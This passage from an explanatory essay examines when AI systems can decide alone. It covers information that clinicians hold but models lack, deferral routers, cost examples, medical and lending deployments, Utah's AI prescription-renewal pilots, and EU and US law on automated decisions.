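These methods give a model a longer list of facts, but a doctor can still choose different questions for each patient. The theory by Iakovlev and Liang favours the longer list when very many facts could matter. It describes each person by *n* yes-or-no facts and an outcome, such as the severity of an illness, that depends on them:

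*y* = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

The human and the algorithm both see the standard facts about a person, such as test results, but they see different selections of the non-standard facts. The *value of context* is the most that the person could gain if the human learned a few well-chosen non-standard facts in addition to the standard ones, compared with learning only the standard ones.

The main result depends on two assumptions. First, people have no idea how the non-standard facts affect the outcome, so relabelling those facts or swapping "yes" and "no" would not change their expectations. Second, a longer list describes the same uncertain outcome in more detail without making it more predictable overall.

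Suppose there are 20 non-standard yes-or-no facts about a patient, each combination of facts has its own independent outcome, and a doctor can learn two of the facts. The other 18 stay unknown, so the doctor has to average over 262,144 possible patients. Even the most favourable of the 211 ways to choose two or fewer facts would on average move the doctor's estimate by less than 1% of a standard deviation. A model given 18 of the facts has to average over only four possible patients, and its predictions would explain about a quarter of the variation in outcomes.

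Not everyone benefits from a more accurate assessment. If workers' pay depends on the assessment, for example, a cautious worker may prefer to be assessed by the human, because a less informed assessment varies less.

As with the broken leg, the result may not hold when people know which facts matter. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear disaster and knows to mention this to a doctor checking for thyroid disease.

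Many medical facts are informative by themselves, such as whether a patient takes a blood thinner, but no single fact in the 20-fact example is. The theory therefore fits readings from a wearable device better than an interview with a patient who has a good idea of what is wrong. Research can also make conversation more useful. If scientists learn which features of a scan predict a disease, a short conversation may be enough to pass on the few that matter.

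### What recording changes

People may say less when they know a machine is recording them. Seven of the 17 Toronto doctors described patients who would disclose some things only under certain conditions. In the Netherlands, most doctors and patients thought a scribe could make it harder to discuss subjects such as domestic violence or addiction. Most patients said they felt no such barrier themselves, but patients who dislike being recorded may have declined the interview. One Dutch doctor became less inclined to make small talk because it made the summaries less accurate, though small talk can be how a doctor learns that a patient has lost a job.

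Information can also change meaning when it is recorded. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician asked whether a patient could hear any voices, and the scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician liked this translation. But a later reader, or a model trained on the notes, might infer a more formal assessment than the clinician had made. The note also leaves out whether the patient hesitated before answering.

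Keeping the recording would preserve the hesitation but reduce privacy. Some Dutch patients and doctors worried about where the transcripts were stored and whether anyone deleted them. Ten of the Toronto doctors found unintended material in their notes, such as casual remarks about family members, who had not agreed to have those remarks put in a medical record.

Doctors may also remember less when they no longer write the notes. Five of the Toronto doctors reported this, and one Dutch doctor said that summarising was part of working out what was wrong. But ten Toronto doctors said they could listen more attentively, and two said they noticed more non-verbal cues.

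All of these doctors were still making the decisions. Experts who only supply data might gradually stop noticing things, because they would have less reason to look and would rarely learn whether their suspicions were right. This is a plausible worry rather than a finding. If nurses in a hospital that relied on CONCERN noticed less, the system's warnings would get worse too.

### Whether the gap will close

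The best argument that the gap is temporary is that people keep finding ways to record things that once seemed impossible to record. For example, a nurse's vague unease turned out to be detectable in the times of routine checks. Scribes have made it much easier to write down what patients say, and language models can use text that older models could not. Once a fact is in the data, every hospital with access to the data can use it, even after the doctor who knew it retires. In Iakovlev and Liang's theory, a model also does not need every fact to do better than a person who asks a few good questions.

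Alur and colleagues point out that people still play a central part in most high-stakes predictions, 70 years after Meehl showed how well formulas do. One explanation is that people have information missing from the data, which no learning algorithm can make up for, however sophisticated. Iakovlev and Liang quote the surgeon Atul Gawande, who wrote that no formula can allow for "the infinite range of such exceptional events". They also note that people can often correct a human evaluator who has missed something important, but can't do the same with an algorithm whose inputs are fixed.

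Alur and colleagues' argument holds for any given set of data, but hospitals can add to their data. The stronger reason to expect a lasting gap is that new things keep happening that no form has a box for yet. For example, a scanner might have broken down this morning, a patient's daughter might have moved away, or a contaminated drug might have appeared in the city.

Both sides can be right. Suppose 100 useful new facts arise in a hospital every month, and each month the hospital records 20% of the facts it has not yet recorded. The number of unrecorded facts will settle at 500, because the hospital then records 100 a month and 100 new ones replace them. If better technology doubles the share to 40%, the number will settle at 250. Each fact is likely to be recorded eventually, but there will always be some that have not been, and these will tend to be recent, rare or private.

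Even if people continue to have information that AI systems lack, that alone would not determine who should make the decision. The nurses in the CONCERN trial knew things that were missing from the vital signs, and their patients benefited when the nurses' concern was passed on through a simple formula. People may still be needed to notice new facts even where a model is better at weighing them.

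## When an AI system can decide alone

Asking a person about a case takes time, and the person may turn a good decision into a bad one. A hospital should therefore consult clinicians when their input actually improves decisions enough to justify the time it takes and the errors they introduce.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients whose records look identical, the model sends them all home after the operation, including the 50 on an unrecorded blood thinner, who have a 60% risk of bleeding. Suppose a missed bleed counts as 4 units of loss, a needless admission as 1, and consulting a clinician as 0.05 per patient, or 50 for all 1,000.

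Admitting a patient on the drug saves 2 units on average. Admitting one of the others by mistake loses about 0.63 units, because most of them would have been fine at home.

| Whom the clinicians admit | Saved | Lost through mistakes | Cost of time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 patients on the drug | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 of the 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 25 of the 50, and 30 others | 50 | 19 | 50 | −19 |

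Even in the last row, the clinicians are good at spotting patients who would bleed. About 31% of the patients they admit would bleed, compared with 10% of all patients. The hospital would still do better not to ask them, just as most of the bail judges would have done better to follow the algorithm.

A hospital can find out which row it is in by having clinicians review a random sample of patients, recording what the model would have done, and comparing the outcomes. It should count any harm to patients who have to wait for a consultation among the drawbacks of consulting.

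### Passing on selected cases

A hospital can use a model that decides some patients' cases itself and passes the others to a human, an approach called *deferral*. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) cites two early papers on how a system can learn to do this, by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

Developers start with past cases for which they have the features, the expert's answer and the true outcome. They work out how costly the model's errors and the expert's errors were, and train a *router* to predict the difference from the features. The router passes a case to the expert when

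expected loss from the model's answer − expected loss from the expert's answer > cost of asking

Madras and colleagues took the expert into account when training the model, so that training could focus on the cases the model would handle itself. Mozannar and Sontag treated "defer" as another answer the model could give. Newer methods can choose among several experts and stay within limits on their workload. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* goes further by letting a system learn to correct an expert's answer instead of using it unchanged. This kind of learning can be slow, because the system may receive an expert's answer only in the cases where it queries the expert.

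A learned router can also choose badly. In their chest X-ray study, Shah and colleagues trained one to select 10% of the images for a radiologist. When finding disease and clearing healthy patients were worth the same, the router gained 29 units of reward per 1,000 X-rays, less than the 39 gained by choosing images at random. When finding disease was worth five times as much, it gained 95, close to the 100 gained by the best method. The router's design affects the result, since one based on a small decision tree came much closer to the best method when the two outcomes were worth the same.

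However, a router cannot identify a patient who is at risk because of a fact it never receives. It can only learn that such facts are common among certain kinds of patient. Suppose the hospital uses the model that also receives data on who has an irregular heartbeat. The 100 patients with this diagnosis, 40 of whom take the blood thinner, get a risk estimate of 28% and are admitted. The remaining 900 get an estimate of about 8% and are sent home.

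If clinicians always discover who takes the drug, consulting them about the 100 patients costs 5 units and saves 38, because they send home the 60 who don't take it. Consulting them about the other 900 costs 45 units and saves 20, because they find 10 more patients on the drug. A good router will therefore refer the 100 to clinicians and let the AI system decide about the 900. This is the right choice on average, but 10 patients with a 60% risk of bleeding go home, and about 6 of them bleed.

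Deferral can also waste what the expert knows, because the system uses either the model's answer or the expert's. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example with four possible outcomes. The model receives a fact based on vital signs that narrows these to two, so it is right half the time. The expert can learn a second fact by talking to the patient. If the expert used only that fact, two outcomes would still be possible, and no way of dividing cases between the model and the expert would raise accuracy above half. A model that received both facts would always be right.

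### Finding the facts a system lacks

If someone already knows which fact the model lacks, the simplest remedy is to ask everyone about it before the model decides. Suppose asking each patient about blood thinners costs 0.01 units and everyone answers correctly.

| Policy | Cost of errors | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with heartbeat data decides alone | 358 | 0 | 358 |
| Clinicians see the 100 patients with an irregular heartbeat | 320 | 5 | 325 |
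| Clinicians see all 1,000 patients | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| All 1,000 patients answer the question | 300 | 10 | 310 |

Asking patients about what they take is the cheapest policy, and it identifies the 10 patients whom the router missed. But it works only for facts that somebody has thought to ask about, and some patients will not know the answer.

Random checks can reveal problems that nobody has thought of. If clinicians talk to a random 5% of the 900 patients the model sends home, they have about a 40% chance of meeting at least one of the 10 on the drug. After ten such groups, the chance is over 99%. The hospital could then start asking every patient about the drug. Until it does, the checks protect very few patients, and clinicians won't learn about the drug if they only reread the record.

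The people affected by a decision often know the fact that the AI system is missing and have a strong reason to mention it. A baker who is refused a loan can explain that last spring's late payments were a customer's fault. However, people mostly object to decisions they dislike. A borrower who gets a loan they can't repay is unlikely to complain, and a patient wrongly told that all is well may not know there is anything to object to. People can also invent favourable facts, so a lender needs some way to check their claims.

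Finally, an organisation can limit a system to cases where hidden facts rarely change the best action. Somebody who understands the subject has to consider which facts could be missing and how much harm their absence could do. Selecting cases by the model's confidence isn't enough, since the model estimated a risk of only 8% for the 10 patients on the drug.

### Eye photographs, chest X-rays and loans

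In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. It analyses photographs of the retina and either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. The trial behind this decision enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The system detected 87% of those who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. The device's limits illustrate how to deal with facts that a photograph may not show. The FDA advised against using it for patients who were pregnant, in whom the disease can progress quickly, or who had symptoms such as blurred vision, so staff have to ask patients about both.

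Reporting normal chest X-rays is another narrow task. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report normal X-rays on its own and leave the rest to radiologists. In a Danish test published in 2023, it wrongly cleared only 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, but it also cleared only 120 of 429 normal ones and left the others to radiologists. ChestLink decides alone only about the image, not the patient's care. Someone who has fallen from a ladder can have a broken rib that the X-ray barely shows, but the doctor who ordered the X-ray knows about the fall and can ask a radiologist to look again.

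Automated consumer credit is older and much more common. Lenders often let software decide the clear applications and send the rest to an underwriter. The car-lending experiment that began in 2013 suggests that lenders lose little by automating the decision when the underwriter would have seen only the same file. But during the pandemic, when the files became misleading, automatically approved car loans did worse than those approved by people. When conditions change, a lender can reduce this risk by immediately narrowing what its software may approve.

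### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can make a decision that normally requires a doctor. In January 2026 the company Doctronic launched a chatbot there that renews prescriptions, after the state agreed to waive some of its rules. The chatbot can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new treatment, change an existing one or prescribe controlled substances.

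Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), patients first prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. The chatbot then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It passes unclear cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one. Physicians gradually check less:

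| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second stage in which Doctronic checks only 10% of cases.

The pharmacy database shows which medicines patients have collected, but little about their health. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full medical record could add, including recent blood tests, blood pressure, new kidney disease or a pregnancy. The database may also show a prescription as active after a hospital has stopped the drug. A chatbot can ask patients about these things, but they may not know their kidney function or may forget to mention a diagnosis.

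The state office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or arrange a free video appointment before renewing a prescription. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage these steps and record why patients decline them. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and some people would go without their medicine if renewals became harder. The office also said that pharmacists and online doctors already renew some prescriptions without a full record. But it acknowledged that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. It also acknowledged that missing information matters most for the long-term conditions the chatbot deals with.

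The office also argued, less convincingly, that the list of drugs already excludes those for which a full record would matter most. Yet in the same memorandum it proposed requiring up-to-date laboratory results before the chatbot renews certain blood thinners, which are on the list.

Blood thinners also worried Alan Smith, the family doctor who heads the state's medical licensing board. Smith told Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that these drugs can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that patients' circumstances have often changed when Smith sees them after six months. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately, warning that people who renew prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence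 Policy (2026) replied that physicians were approving every renewal and that the system would have to prove consistently safe before this changed.

The office's memorandum also proposed set questions for three blood thinners. Before each renewal, the chatbot would ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers such as aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician. Patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. This combination of questions, human checks and a narrower scope makes sense because each can catch cases that the others miss.

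In the first five months, the AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician looked at the remaining 9%. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases. That figure is biased in the system's favor, because a second opinion on only the disputed cases can raise the approval rate but can't lower it. The system passed the other 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

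According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, and there was no robust evidence of benefits yet. The safety record is weak evidence of how the system would do alone, because physicians had to authorise every renewal and were still doing so about seven months after the launch. The first stage also has only 250 patients. Even if none of them came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three.

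Utah has nevertheless expanded the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. The Nolla pilot lets AI issue first-time prescriptions for acne, based on a questionnaire and a face scan. Under the company's plan, described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more, a physician reviews every case afterwards. Physicians then review a 10% sample each month. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. A face scan can't show whether a patient is pregnant, which matters for some acne drugs, so that information has to come from the patient's answers.

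### Reviewers who see only the model's inputs

Most of the checks in Utah measure whether a physician agrees with the AI system. In the first stage, physicians used the information the AI system had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient on a blood thinner did not mention black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, neither the system nor the physician would have that information, so both could make the same wrong decision in every such case.

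A person who has only the same inputs as a model cannot improve its decisions if the model already makes the best use of them. Real models make mistakes, though, and a physician may notice that a chatbot has misread an answer or overlooked a dangerous combination of drugs. This kind of review can correct mistakes the model makes because it is less capable than the physician, but not mistakes caused by missing information.

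Reviewers can still notice that information is missing. In *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, ACDIS, a US association of medical documentation specialists, reports that the physicians who did not approve a renewal wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Their request helps the decision only if somebody obtains the results, so a reviewer needs the time and authority to ask for them.

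The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI system as often as with one another, and that an independent evaluation had begun. To test whether the system lacked relevant facts, evaluators would have to give some physicians more information than it had, for example by having them call a random sample of patients or read those patients' full medical records. They could then count how often the extra information would have changed the decision.

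### The law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These rights let people add facts the system lacked, although usually only after the decision.

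An organisation can't avoid these rules by having an employee sign off on a score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders. The court decided that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

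Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness and many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require overseers to have any information that the system lacks, so a reviewer who sees only the model's inputs could meet these requirements. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI in products such as medical devices.

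US federal credit law requires lenders to explain refusals but gives rejected applicants no general right to a human decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the credit bureau and explain that the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. This *adverse-action notice* helps when a recorded fact is wrong, but it is less useful when a fact is missing, because it can list only the reasons the lender had. The baker's notice would mention the late payments but not the hotel that caused them. The baker could still work out from the notice what needs explaining, but the lender would not have to change its decision.

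US law treats medical software that helps a professional differently from software that replaces one. Software that analyses medical images is a device and falls under the FDA's authority. Some other software is exempt if it supports a health professional's decision and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. A system that decides alone does not meet these conditions, because no professional is making the decision.

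The states regulate the practice of medicine, so Utah's trial tests where this federal authority ends. Doctronic's executives consider their system part of medical practice, but some experts think it needs FDA oversight. The executives would not tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and lawmakers in states including Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services.
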